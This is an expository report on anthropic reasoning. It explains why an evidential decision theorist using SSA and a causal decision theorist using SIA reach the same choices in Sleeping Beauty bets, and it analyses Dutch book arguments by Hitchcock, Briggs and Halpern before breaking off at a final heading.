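# Why evidential agents using SSA and causal agents using SIA can reach the same decisions

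## What are SSA, SIA, CDT and EDT?

A person can be unsure both what the world is like and where in the world she is. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, adapts an example from the philosopher John Perry about a man who has lost his memory and is wandering around a university library. He finds a biography of himself that gives the floor and aisle where its subject now stands. He still can't find the way out, because he doesn't know that he is its subject. Philosophers use the term *self-locating beliefs* for beliefs about who, where or when one is.

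Such beliefs are usually easy to handle, but they get difficult when several people, or several wakings of one person, might share the same evidence, and the number of these people or wakings depends on what the agent wants to find out. An agent in that position needs a rule for her beliefs and a rule for her choices. The two best-known rules for belief are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), and the two best-known rules for choice are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Either rule for belief can be combined with either rule for choice. An agent who uses EDT with SSA often chooses the same act as one who uses CDT with SIA, even though the two assign different probabilities.

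### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

The standard example comes from *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000). On Sunday, researchers explain their whole plan to Beauty and put her to sleep. They then toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep on. If it lands Tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The wakings feel exactly alike. When Beauty wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed Heads?

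There are two quick answers. On Sunday she gave Heads 1/2, and she has learnt nothing since, because she knew all along that she would wake; so 1/2. Or else: run the experiment many times, and about a third of all the wakings will be wakings after Heads; so 1/3. Elga defends the second. (The researchers may toss the coin before Monday's waking or after it. They need the result only on Tuesday, and both sides agree that the timing makes no difference.)

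A similar thought experiment replaces the drug with the creation of people. In *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom, 2002), a machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world and creates two men on Heads or one on Tails, each in his own dark room. The first man has a black beard and the second, if there is one, a white beard. Everyone knows the set-up, but nobody can see his own beard until the lights come on. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) has the machine create two people on Tails instead, which is more convenient because Tails then means "more than one of you" in both thought experiments.

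### Two rules for belief

An agent's *copies* in a world are all the people or wakings in that world that have exactly the same evidence as she does, including herself. Beauty has one copy if the coin landed Heads and two if it landed Tails.

Under SSA, you keep the ordinary probability of each possible world, then reason as if you were drawn at random from a set of observers in that world, called your reference class. Beauty therefore assigns 1/2 to Heads, all of it to the single Monday waking. She also assigns 1/2 to Tails, split evenly between the Monday and Tuesday wakings.

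Under SIA, you reason as if you were randomly drawn from all *possible* observers, so a world gains probability in proportion to the number of observers in it who could be you. Three wakings could be Beauty's present one. Each belongs to a world with ordinary probability 1/2, so the three carry equal weight.

| Credence on waking | Monday, Heads | Monday, Tails | Tuesday, Tails | Heads in total |
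|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A *credence* is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. People who give Heads a credence of 1/2 on waking are called halfers, and those who give it 1/3 are called thirders. In the incubator case, the first room corresponds to Monday and the second room to Tuesday.

It helps to have both rules as formulas. Let $P(w)$ be the ordinary probability of a world $w$, let $N_w$ be the number of the agent's copies in it, and let $R_w$ be the number of members of her reference class in it. Then

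$$P_{\text{SSA}}(w) \propto P(w)\,\frac{N_w}{R_w}, \qquad P_{\text{SIA}}(w) \propto P(w)\,N_w .$$

The fraction $N_w/R_w$ is the chance that a random member of the reference class in $w$ has the agent's evidence. When Beauty wakes, the fraction is 1 in both worlds because all the wakings in the experiment are alike, so SSA leaves the coin's probabilities unchanged. SIA doesn't use this fraction. It multiplies the probability of Tails by two and that of Heads by one, which after rescaling gives 2/3 for Tails and 1/3 for Heads.

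The meaning of "SIA" has changed. In 2002, Bostrom used it only for the rule that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. He then considered combining this rule with SSA. The rule multiplies a world's weight by $R_w$ and SSA multiplies it by $N_w/R_w$, so the $R_w$ cancels, leaving the second formula. Armstrong follows the most common usage and calls this combination SIA, as this report does from here on. Because $R_w$ cancels, people who use SIA, unlike those who use SSA, don't have to worry about the reference class as long as it includes every situation the agent might be in.

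### What the reference class does

Suppose Beauty wakes on Monday and someone later tells her that it is Monday. She now has exactly one copy in each world, so $N_w = 1$ in both. Under SIA, her credence in Heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Under SSA, her new credence depends on whom she includes in her reference class.

If the reference class contains every waking in the experiment, $R_w$ is 1 for Heads and 2 for Tails. Heads gets a weight of 1/2 and Tails a weight of 1/4, so her credence in Heads rises to 2/3. David Lewis took this position in his 2001 reply to Elga. If the class is instead *minimal*, meaning it contains only her copies, the Tuesday waking drops out once she knows that it isn't Tuesday, so $R_w$ is 1 in both worlds and her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. Someone who answers 1/2 both on waking and after learning that it is Monday is called a *double halfer*.

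The gap between 2/3 and 1/2 grows with the number of wakings. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, considers a version in which Tails leads to a million further wakings after Monday's. A thirder then wakes with a credence in Heads of 1 in 1,000,002 and raises it to 1/2 on learning that it is Monday. Lewis's halfer wakes with a credence of 1/2 and raises it to 1,000,001 in 1,000,002 on learning the same thing, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet. The double halfer stays at 1/2 after learning that it is Monday.

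Elga's argument for 1/3 has two steps, and hardly anyone in this debate objects to the first. If Beauty learned that the coin landed Tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so Monday-Tails and Tuesday-Tails should get equal credence. The second step assumes that the researchers toss the coin on Monday night. If Beauty learned that it is Monday, her credence in Heads should be 1/2, because she would be predicting the toss of a fair coin. That credence should also match her earlier credence in Heads conditional on its being Monday. So Monday-Heads and Monday-Tails should get equal credence too, which gives all three possibilities 1/3.

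Lewis denies that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. He thinks this news is evidence about the future, because it tells her that she is not now in it, and that such evidence can make it reasonable for her credence to differ from the coin's known chance. The double halfer accepts the 1/2 but denies that Beauty's credence after the news should equal her earlier credence in heads conditional on its being Monday.

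There is an argument against that second move in Bostrom's own incubator example. When the lights come on, a man who sees that he has a white beard can be certain that the machine created two men. Since a white beard would raise his credence in Tails, a black beard must lower it and make him more confident of Heads. If all the men are in the reference class, his credence in Heads is again 2/3. Bostrom adopted that answer as a working assumption in the early chapters of his 2002 book. By 2007 he had a reply for Beauty's case, which is that the Beauty who knows it is Monday is at a different point in her life from the Beauty who was still wondering. The earlier one gave no credence to being somebody who already knows the day, so her conditional credences were about something else, and the later one doesn't have to adopt them. He calls the result a hybrid model and maintains that it respects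 the ordinary rule for updating on evidence if the evidence is described carefully enough.

The definition of SSA does not fix how wide the reference class should be. Bostrom varies the incubator so that the second room contains a rock instead of a man. A black-bearded man who finds himself in the first room should then keep his credence at 1/2, since he could not have found himself being a rock. If the second room contains a white-bearded man, the wide reference class gives 2/3. The boundary of the reference class must lie somewhere between the rock and the man.

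### Two rules for choice

CDT is the rule: choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. EDT is the rule: choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on your choosing it, including what it tells you about the choices of your copies. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* writes both as weighted averages. Let $S_1, \dots, S_n$ be the ways the world might be, and let $O_i$ be the outcome of act $A$ if $S_i$ is the case. With $U$ for utility and $Cr$ for credence,

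$$EU_{\text{CDT}}(A) = \sum_i U(O_i)\,Cr(S_i \,/\!/\, A), \qquad EU_{\text{EDT}}(A) = \sum_i U(O_i)\,Cr(S_i \mid A).$$

The only difference is in the second factor. $Cr(S_i \mid A)$ is the ordinary conditional probability of $S_i$ given the news that I do $A$. $Cr(S_i \,/\!/\, A)$ is the probability that $S_i$ *would* be the case if I did $A$. When my act has no influence on $S_i$, this second probability equals my present credence in $S_i$, however strongly $A$ and $S_i$ are correlated.

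The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Two prisoners must separately decide whether to confess. Each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves eight years. Each cares only about her own sentence.

In the causal calculation, let $p$ be your credence that your partner confesses, which your choice does not affect. Confessing has expected utility $-5p$, and silence has $-8p - (1-p) = -1 - 7p$. Confessing is better by $1 + 2p$ years for any $p$, so a causal decision theorist confesses.

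Now suppose your partner is your exact duplicate, reasoning from the same evidence in the same way, so you are certain she will do whatever you do. Conditional on your confessing, she confesses too and you serve five years, whereas conditional on your silence you serve one. An evidential decision theorist therefore stays silent. This reasoning doesn't require a perfect duplicate. The textbook uses a partner who matches your choice with probability 0.8, which gives expected utilities of $-4$ for confessing and $-2.4$ for silence. With these prison terms, silence has the higher expected utility whenever the probability of a match is above 2/3.

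Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether causal or evidential decision theory is right, and most of the argument has been about Newcomb's problem. A demon who predicts people very reliably has put a million pounds in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take the thousand pounds in plain view. At 95% reliability, the evidential expected value is 950,000 pounds for taking one box and 51,000 for taking both, so the evidential theorist takes one. The causal theorist takes both, because the contents are already settled and a friend who could see inside the closed box would advise taking both whatever it contained. The evidential theorist objects that people who take one box nearly always get the million, and the causal theorist replies that those people were lucky to be offered a full box.

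Beauty's wakings are like the duplicate prisoners. She has the same beliefs, desires and way of deciding on Monday and Tuesday, so, as Briggs points out, she can be confident that she chooses the same way on both days. Her Monday choice doesn't cause her Tuesday choice, since the drug erases her memory of it, but each choice is very good evidence of the other. If Beauty follows EDT, she takes her choice at the other waking into account, and if she follows CDT, she treats it as fixed.

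### Credences and odds

You can normally infer a person's credence from the bets she accepts. If her credence in Heads is 1/2, she will stake a dollar on it if the profit from winning is at least a dollar. The underlying principle, which Yamada states in *Beauty, Odds, and Credence*, is that a bet is fair when the ratio of the net gain if you win to the net loss if you lose equals the ratio of your credence in losing to your credence in winning.

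The word "net" matters because a bettor's stake can differ from what she stands to lose. Suppose a government refunds half of every losing stake. A dollar bet on Heads with a fair coin then risks only fifty cents, so a profit of fifty cents makes the bet fair. The bettor accepts odds of 1/2 to 1 even though she thinks Heads and Tails are equally likely. Somebody who saw only the odds and didn't know about the refund would wrongly conclude that she gives Heads a probability of 2/3.

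A bet that the agent takes several times has the opposite effect. Suppose a bookie offers Beauty the same bet at every waking. She stakes a dollar and wins a profit of $k$ dollars if the coin landed Heads. She places one bet and gains $k$ dollars if it landed Heads, but places two bets and loses two dollars if it landed Tails. Over many repetitions, the coin lands Heads in half the runs, so she breaks even when $k = 2$. Fair odds of 2 to 1 would suggest that her credence in Heads is 1/3, but the calculation used only the fairness of the coin. Yamada concludes that thirders, halfers and double halfers should all accept these odds. If the bookie offers the bet only after Beauty has heard that it is Monday, there is one bet per run and the fair odds are 1 to 1, again whatever her credence.

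So we can't infer Beauty's credence from her bets alone. The odds she accepts also depend on whether she counts the loss at the other waking when she evaluates the current bet, and CDT and EDT differ on this.

Halfers and thirders disagree about a single run of the experiment, and Bostrom argues that the long run does not favour thirders, even though two thirds of the wakings follow Tails. If Beauty goes through the experiment many times without knowing which run she is in, the wakings after Heads and the wakings after Tails mostly exist in the same world, and SSA tells her to treat herself as a random one of them. His model gives Heads a probability of 5/12 for two runs and very close to 1/3 for thousands.

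The sum that gave $k = 2$ is an example of *ex ante* value, which means value as judged from before the experiment, with the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. For a policy $\pi$, a plan that fixes what the agent does at every waking, it is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_w P(w)\,V(\pi, w),$$

where $V(\pi, w)$ is the total that the policy earns in world $w$. The policy of always taking the bet on Heads has ex ante value $\tfrac{1}{2}k - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2$, which is positive when $k$ is above 2. Neither SSA nor SIA enters into it. In Beauty's case it is the calculation that she could do for herself on Sunday. The incubator has no Sunday and nobody around to do the sum, but an imagined outsider who knew the set-up could do it just as well.

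A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together lose money in every outcome. For instance, someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and gets $1 back whether or not it rains. Philosophers take being vulnerable to a Dutch book as a sign that something is wrong with the agent's credences, or with how she acts on them.

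Briggs adds the condition that the agent must be willing to take the bets even when she knows exactly how the bookie decides which bets to offer. A bookie who sells tickets on rain only when he knows it will stay dry can take money from anybody, so his success is no evidence that his customers' credences are faulty. The condition is easy to break by accident in Beauty's case. If a bookie approaches her only on Mondays and she knows this, she learns from his arrival what day it is and her credences change. If she doesn't know this, any sure profit he makes comes from her ignorance of his habits.

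## Why do the two pairings give the same answer?

Suppose Beauty knows that a bookie offers her the same bet at every waking. Tails should then count for more in her decision than it would if she bet only once. She can allow for this by raising her credence in Tails, as SIA requires, or by leaving her credence at 1/2 and following EDT in counting the money from both wakings. An agent who uses CDT with SIA makes only the first adjustment, and an agent who uses EDT with SSA makes only the second. Each agent multiplies by the number of wakings once, so both compare the same products.

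### The derivation

As before, $P(w)$ is the ordinary probability of a world $w$ and $N_w$ is the number of the agent's copies in it. Let $x_w$ be the amount that one acceptance of the bet adds to her total winnings in $w$. It is negative in worlds where the bet loses.

An agent who uses SIA has a credence of $P(w)N_w/Z$ in $w$, where $Z = \sum_v P(v)N_v$ makes the credences add up to 1. If she also uses CDT, she counts only what her present choice causes, which is one acceptance, worth $x_w$. The expected gain from accepting rather than refusing is therefore

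$$G_{\text{CDT+SIA}} = \sum_w \frac{P(w)N_w}{Z}\,x_w = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_w P(w)\,N_w\,x_w .$$

Now take an agent who uses EDT with SSA, and suppose that her reference class is minimal, since a larger class can change the result. Then $R_w = N_w$ in every world where she has copies, and her credence in each of those worlds is $P(w)/K$, where $K$ is the ordinary probability that she has at least one copy. (In Beauty's case $K = 1$, because she wakes whatever the coin does.) If she accepts, she concludes that all $N_w$ copies accept, and between them they add $N_w x_w$. If she refuses, they all refuse and add nothing. Her expected gain is

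$$G_{\text{EDT+SSA}} = \sum_{w:\,N_w>0} \frac{P(w)}{K}\,N_w\,x_w = \frac{1}{K}\sum_w P(w)\,N_w\,x_w .$$

The two sums have the same terms, and $Z$ and $K$ are positive and don't depend on the bet, so whenever one agent expects to gain by accepting, the other does too. With more than two options, both agents rank them by $\sum_w P(w)N_w x_w(a)$, where $x_w(a)$ is what each copy adds by doing $a$. This sum is also the ex ante value of the policy of doing $a$ at every waking, so both agents do what Beauty would have wanted on Sunday. Briggs derives the same condition for both pairings as a step in a proof about Dutch books.

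Both agents add up the money from every waking, weighted by $P(w)$, and they get the same total because they only do the steps in a different order. The evidential agent takes each world once, adds up the money from all the wakings in it, and multiplies the sum by $P(w)$. The causal agent treats every waking as a separate possibility with weight $P(w)$, multiplies that weight by the money at that waking alone, and then adds the results.

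The two pairings also agree when the wakings pay different amounts. Suppose that a ticket pays £1 on Monday after Tails, 40p on Tuesday after Tails and nothing after Heads, and that Beauty can't tell which day it is. With SIA and CDT, she gives each of the three wakings a credence of 1/3 and will pay up to a third of £1.40, or about 47p. With SSA and EDT, she gives Tails a credence of 1/2, so she expects to receive half of £1.40, or 70p. She would buy two tickets after Tails and one after Heads, an average of one and a half, so her limit is again about 47p. The causal agent's limit depends on her giving the two Tails wakings equal credence, but the evidential agent's doesn't, because the total after Tails is the same whichever of the two wakings she is in.

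A causal agent who cares about her total winnings can leave the other waking out of her calculation, because it changes the expected winnings from buying and from refusing by the same amount. Schwarz (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, shows this with a halfer who can pay $40 at each waking for a ticket that pays $100 on Heads. If she is sure that she buys at the other waking too, she expects to lose $10 by buying now and $20 by refusing. If she is sure that she doesn't buy at the other waking, she expects to gain $10 by buying now and nothing by refusing. If she thinks both equally likely, she expects to break even by buying now and lose $10 by refusing. Buying now is $10 better in all three cases.

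An evidential halfer refuses this ticket because she expects to win $60 after Heads and lose $80 after Tails, an average loss of $10. A causal thirder also refuses it, because a third of $60 minus two thirds of $40 is a loss of $6.67. The causal halfer, however, would accept it.

### A coupon that pays on Tails

Armstrong uses a simpler bet. At every waking, Beauty may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed Tails. Let its price be $c$ pounds. If she plans on Sunday to buy it at every waking, she expects

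$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2(1-c) = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c ,$$

so she would want her later self to buy at any price below 2/3 of a pound, about 67p, and to refuse at any price above it.

When she wakes, she might use any of four pairings. Each combines a credence in Tails (1/2 with SSA or 2/3 with SIA) with the gain she counts if the coin landed Tails ($1-c$ with CDT or $2(1-c)$ with EDT). After Heads she wakes only once, so she counts a loss of $c$ under every pairing.

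| Pairing | Credence in Tails | Gain counted on Tails | Expected gain from buying | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 2/3 | $1-c$ | $\tfrac{2}{3} - c$ | 2/3 |
| EDT with SSA | 1/2 | $2(1-c)$ | $1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c$ | 2/3 |
| CDT with SSA | 1/2 | $1-c$ | $\tfrac{1}{2} - c$ | 1/2 |
| EDT with SIA | 2/3 | $2(1-c)$ | $\tfrac{4}{3} - \tfrac{5}{3}c$ | 4/5 |

The agent who uses EDT with SSA and the agent who uses CDT with SIA both set the price that Beauty would have chosen on Sunday. The agent who uses CDT with SSA doesn't adjust for the second waking. The agent who uses EDT with SIA adjusts for it twice, once in her credence and once in the payoffs.

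These two pairings can lead to bad decisions. If the coupon costs 60p, always buying it gains an average of 10p per run of the experiment, but the agent who uses CDT with SSA declines to buy. At 75p, always buying loses an average of 12.5p per run. In a thousand runs with 500 Heads and 500 Tails, the buyer loses £375 after Heads and wins only £250 after Tails. The agent who uses EDT with SIA still buys, expecting to gain about 8p.

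Now let Tails lead to $N$ wakings instead of two. The credence in Tails stays at 1/2 under SSA and becomes $N/(N+1)$ under SIA, while the evidential agent counts $N(1-c)$ after Tails. The highest acceptable prices become:

| Pairing | $N$ wakings on Tails | $N = 1$ | $N = 2$ | $N = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | $N/(N+1)$ | 50p | 67p | 91p |
| EDT with SSA | $N/(N+1)$ | 50p | 67p | 91p |
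| CDT with SSA | $1/2$ | 50p | 50p | 50p |
| EDT with SIA | $N^2/(N^2+1)$ | 50p | 80p | 99p |

If there is a single waking whichever way the coin lands, all four prices are the same. The choice of credences and decision theory affects the price here only when the number of copies depends on the coin. For larger $N$, the first two rows still agree with each other and with the ex ante calculation, $\tfrac{1}{2}(-c) + \tfrac{1}{2}N(1-c)$, which gives the same limit of $N/(N+1)$.

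Of the other two pairings, CDT with SSA can do worse than EDT with SIA. With ten wakings on Tails and a coupon at 60p, the agent who uses CDT with SSA passes up an average of £1.70 per run, and the amount she can miss grows without limit as $N$ grows. The agent who uses EDT with SIA can lose at most an average of 50p per run on this coupon, however many wakings there are. She loses money only after Heads, which comes up half the time, and she then holds a single coupon that cost less than a pound.

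### The two agents expect different amounts of money

The two agents agree on which act is best, but not on how much money they expect to make. At a price of 60p, the evidential halfer expects to gain 10p by buying, and the causal thirder expects to gain 6.7p.

Over a thousand runs, with 500 Heads and 500 Tails, always buying earns £100. That is 10p per run, or 6.7p for each of the fifteen hundred wakings. The evidential halfer calculates the average per run, because she treats her choice as settling what happens in the whole run. The causal thirder calculates the average per waking. The average per run is $Z/K$ times the average per waking, where $Z/K$ is the expected number of copies given that there is at least one. This ratio is 3/2 here, and would be 5.5 with ten wakings on Tails.

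They also disagree about the total winnings of the run they are in. Suppose the causal thirder has decided to buy and is confident that she does the same at the other waking, if there is one. She gives probability 1/3 to Heads, where she loses 60p, and 2/3 to Tails, where she wins 80p, so she forecasts a gain of about 33p for the whole run. The evidential halfer makes the same purchases and forecasts 10p. The causal thirder's higher forecast doesn't make her any keener to buy, because she expects about 27p of it from the other waking even if she refuses now. She credits the present purchase with the remaining 6.7p.

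An observer who can see only what the two agents buy won't notice any of this, because multiplying all of an agent's expected gains by 3/2 doesn't change which is largest or whether any is above zero. He could find out by asking the agents how confident they are of Tails, or how much they expect to have won when the experiment is over.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumed that all the copies in a world choose alike. Only the evidential agent's calculation needs this, because she multiplies $x_w$ by the full $N_w$. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of the halfer position, describes a causal agent as one who believes that her other self may decide either way, and rejects CDT for this problem. But CDT doesn't require that belief. A causal agent can be certain that she chooses alike at both wakings, as in the forecast of 33p above, and still treat the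 other choice as one that her present choice can't change.

The two pairings still give the same answer when copies choose at random. If Beauty decides by rolling a die, she may buy on Monday and refuse on Tuesday, but, as Armstrong notes, she would choose the same probability of buying both times. If that probability is $q$, both agents' expected gains are $q$ times what they would be if she bought for certain, so the ranking doesn't change.

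The two pairings agree exactly only if the copies are sure to choose alike, as exact copies would be. Suppose an evidential halfer thinks that the other waking matches her choice with probability $r$, whichever choice she makes. After Tails, she expects $1 + r$ purchases if she buys and $1 - r$ if she refuses, so buying adds $2r$ purchases rather than two. Her highest price for the coupon is then $2r/(1+2r)$. With a perfect match this is 67p, as before. At $r = 0.8$, the figure from the textbook's prisoner's dilemma, it is 62p, and at $r = 0.5$, where her choice is no evidence about the other waking's, it falls to the causal halfer's 50p. The causal thirder pays up to 67p whatever $r$ is.

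The two pairings can also give different answers if the evidential agent takes her choice as evidence about the choices of people who don't have exactly her evidence, because the multiplier is then no longer $N_w$. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a variant of Beauty's case in which her choice is also evidence about what she chooses at wakings with different but symmetric information, and argues that evidential halfers and thirders both lose money in it.

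Her choice also must not be evidence about the coin. Suppose that, only after Tails, the researchers secretly give Beauty a drug that makes people more willing to buy things. She knows they plan to do this but can't feel the drug, so buying is evidence for Tails. If this evidence raises an evidential halfer's credence in Tails from 1/2 to 0.6, she will pay up to 75p for the coupon. The causal thirder uses the credence she had before she considered buying, so her limit stays at 67p. Bets can also cause problems in more ordinary ways. Schwarz gives the examples of a bet that you won't bet today, and of a bettor who thinks she will go to hell for betting. In the second case, the bettor expects a harm beyond the bet's stated terms, and $x_w$ would have to include it.

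The payoffs must also be additive, meaning that each copy's choice adds its own amount to the total, whatever the others choose. Otherwise the causal agent has no fixed $x_w$ to count, because the effect of her purchase depends on the other purchases. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Conitzer shows that in additive problems the decisions of a causal thirder, who uses CDT and SIA, always maximise her overall expected payout. A causal halfer's decisions sometimes don't, as with the coupon at 60p.

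Finally, the agent has to care about the total winnings, valuing a pound won at the other waking as much as a pound won now. This is natural if Beauty's winnings all go into one bank account, or to a cause she supports at every waking. It is less obvious for the people the incubator creates, who may be selfish.

### What an agent's choices reveal

Armstrong writes that an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA "generally reaches the same decisions" as a causal decision theorist who uses SIA, and so "neither her anthropic probability theory nor her decision theory can be independently deduced" from what she does. In an earlier technical report, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Anthropics* (2012), he argued that agents can calculate different probabilities and still always make the same decisions.

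The word "generally" allows exceptions, which Armstrong doesn't list at that point. The two agents agree exactly, for every price and any number of copies, when all the assumptions above hold, so an exception requires at least one of them to fail. Even then the agents may happen to choose alike, but the derivation no longer guarantees it.

We can't always infer Beauty's credence from her bets independently of her decision theory. Suppose we know that she cares about her total winnings and that she buys the coupon at any price up to 67p. We can rule out CDT with SSA, under which she would stop at 50p, and EDT with SIA, under which she would go on to 80p. But we can't tell whether she uses CDT with SIA or EDT with SSA. If we also learn that she is a causal decision theorist, we can infer that her credence in Tails is 2/3, and if we learn that she is an evidential one, that it is 1/2. If she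 had stopped at 50p or 80p instead, we could have inferred both her credence and her decision theory from that price.

Armstrong adds that the outcome depends on how much responsibility an agent takes for a joint decision. Suppose an agent knows that $N_w$ copies act together and that their acceptances are worth $N_w x_w$, but credits herself with only her share of the result. She divides by $N_w$ and gets $x_w$, as a causal agent would. She will then pay up to 67p for the coupon with SIA but only 50p with SSA, even though she accepts that her choice is evidence of what her copies do. So if an agent will pay up to 67p and believes that her copies' choices are correlated with hers, we still can't safely infer that her credence is 1/2 unless we also know how much of the joint result she credits to herself.

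## What do the Dutch book arguments prove?

While arguing about which credence is right, philosophers found that the two pairings agree. Some hoped to settle the question with a Dutch book. They reasoned that Beauty shouldn't give Heads 1/2 on waking if a bookie can use that credence alone to lead her into a certain loss. Philosophers call these Dutch books *diachronic* because the bets come at different times, some on Sunday and some on waking.

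### Hitchcock's bets against halfers

Hitchcock (2004) gives a Dutch book argument for 1/3 in *Beauty and the Bets*. On Sunday, a bookie offers Beauty a ticket that costs $15 and pays $30 if the coin lands Tails. At every waking, he offers her a ticket that costs $10 and pays $20 if the coin landed Heads. A halfer assigns each outcome probability 1/2 on Sunday and at every waking, so she thinks both prices are fair. If the bookie makes each offer a few cents better than fair, she should accept.

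Briggs writes the few cents as multiples of a small amount $\varepsilon$. In dollars, Beauty's gains and losses are then:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | $-15 + 2\varepsilon$ | $15 + \varepsilon$ |
| Waking bet, each time | $10 + \varepsilon$ | $-10 + \varepsilon$ |
| Total | $-5 + 3\varepsilon$ | $-5 + 3\varepsilon$ |

After Heads she makes the waking bet once, and after Tails she makes it twice. Either way she ends up about $5 poorer.

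A bookie who knew what day it was might be cheating Beauty. Hitchcock rules this out by having the bookie sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty, so he can't tell the wakings apart either and has to offer the same bet at each one. Briggs thinks the bookie's knowledge is irrelevant, since he could mislead her without meaning to. Hitchcock's book also meets Briggs's own condition for a fair Dutch book, because Beauty knows she will be offered the waking bet once after Heads and twice after Tails.

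But will a halfer accept the waking bet? Arntzenius (2002), in *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty*, had anticipated a version of this book two years earlier and, as Briggs reports, pointed out that she accepts only if she is also a causal decision theorist. He compared Beauty's situation to a prisoner's dilemma with two players. Briggs gets the same answer from the expected values alone. A causal halfer counts one bet whichever way the coin landed, so she expects to gain

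$$\tfrac12(10+\varepsilon) + \tfrac12(-10+\varepsilon) = \varepsilon .$$

An evidential halfer counts two bets after Tails, so she expects

$$\tfrac12(10+\varepsilon) + \tfrac12(-20+2\varepsilon) = -5 + \tfrac32\varepsilon .$$

She buys the Sunday ticket and refuses the waking one, so she is left with an ordinary coin bet, which she may win or lose. Hitchcock's Dutch book is therefore an argument against a credence of 1/2 only for people who already accept CDT.

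### Books against thirders

Thirders look vulnerable to Dutch books for a different reason. On Sunday a thirder gives Heads 1/2, and on waking she gives it 1/3, although she knew all along that she would wake. Under *conditionalization*, the usual rule for updating, you adopt the credence you previously had conditional on what you have now learnt. *Bayesian Beauty* cites a well-known result that an agent can avoid diachronic Dutch books only by planning to update this way, but notes that thirders seem to break the rule without being vulnerable.

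Halpern, in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, does describe a book against them. On Sunday, Beauty can pay $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on Heads. On waking, she can pay $20 for a ticket that pays $30 on Tails, which is a fair price if her credence in Tails is 2/3. Suppose she ends up with one of each. On Heads she gains $15 and loses $20, and on Tails she loses $15 and gains $10, so she loses $5 either way.

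The difficulty is that she wakes twice after Tails. Briggs asks how often the bookie offers the second ticket:

- If he offers it at both wakings, Beauty gains $10 twice after Tails and finishes the run $5 ahead, so there is no sure loss.
- If he offers it only on Monday and Beauty knows this, the offer tells her that it is Monday. Her credence in Tails drops to 1/2, the ticket is worth $15 to her, and she won't pay $20 for it.

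The bookie can guarantee a profit only if Beauty expects two offers after Tails but gets one, in which case he has misled her about the bets.

Briggs's objection doesn't fully apply to Halpern's own version, in which the bookie offers the ticket at every waking but it counts only once per run. If Beauty buys it twice after Tails, she pays $20 once and collects $30 once. Nobody deceives her, but it is no longer clear that a thirder should buy. In a similar game, Halpern lets each of the two Tails wakings count for half of the prize. If the ticket works that way, buying it now adds only $5 after Tails. A causal thirder then expects $\tfrac23 \cdot 5 - \tfrac13 \cdot 20$, a loss of $3.33, and refuses. An evidential thirder counts the full $10 and breaks even, so she would buy if offered a few extra cents.

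Beauty might win or lose money at every waking, win or lose it once per run, or get only a single offer per run. Halpern thinks it is unclear which of these games is the right one for finding out her credence.

Briggs has a book that catches evidential thirders without any special rule about settling the bets:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | $15 + 2\varepsilon$ | $-15 + \varepsilon$ |
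| Waking bet, each time | $-20 + \varepsilon$ | $5 + \varepsilon$ |
| Total | $-5 + 3\varepsilon$ | $-5 + 3\varepsilon$ |

Halpern's ticket gains $10 after Tails, and the waking bet splits that gain into two payments of $5. An evidential thirder values the bet at $\tfrac13(-20+\varepsilon) + \tfrac23(10+2\varepsilon) = \tfrac53\varepsilon$, so she accepts it.

The Sunday bet in each book is worth $\tfrac32\varepsilon$ to anyone who thinks the coin is fair, so all four kinds of agent take it. They differ over the waking bets:

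| Pairing | Value of Hitchcock's waking bet | Value of Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | $-\tfrac{10}{3} + \varepsilon$ | $-\tfrac{10}{3} + \varepsilon$ |
| EDT with SSA | $-5 + \tfrac32\varepsilon$ | $-5 + \tfrac32\varepsilon$ |
| CDT with SSA | $\varepsilon$ | $-\tfrac{15}{2} + \varepsilon$ |
| EDT with SIA | $-10 + \tfrac53\varepsilon$ | $\tfrac53\varepsilon$ |

Each Dutch book works against only one kind of agent. The causal halfer overvalues bets on Heads, so Hitchcock's bookie sells her those when she wakes. The evidential thirder overvalues bets on Tails, so Briggs's bookie sells her those instead.

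The Sunday bets only even out a loss that the waking bets already produce on average. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, an agent who accepts Hitchcock's waking bet every time gains $10 after Heads and loses $20 after Tails, for an average loss of $5 per run. The Sunday bet is fair, so it leaves that average unchanged while making the loss $5 in both outcomes.

A bookie can do this with any waking bet that Beauty accepts at an average loss. An evidential thirder who buys the coupon from the previous section at 75p loses 75p after Heads and gains 50p after Tails. If on Sunday the bookie also sells her an even bet that wins 62.5p on Heads and loses 62.5p on Tails, she loses 12.5p whatever happens. In these examples, a sure loss is just an average loss plus a fair bet, and Beauty can protect herself by refusing every waking bet with a negative ex ante value.

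### Why the other two pairings are safe

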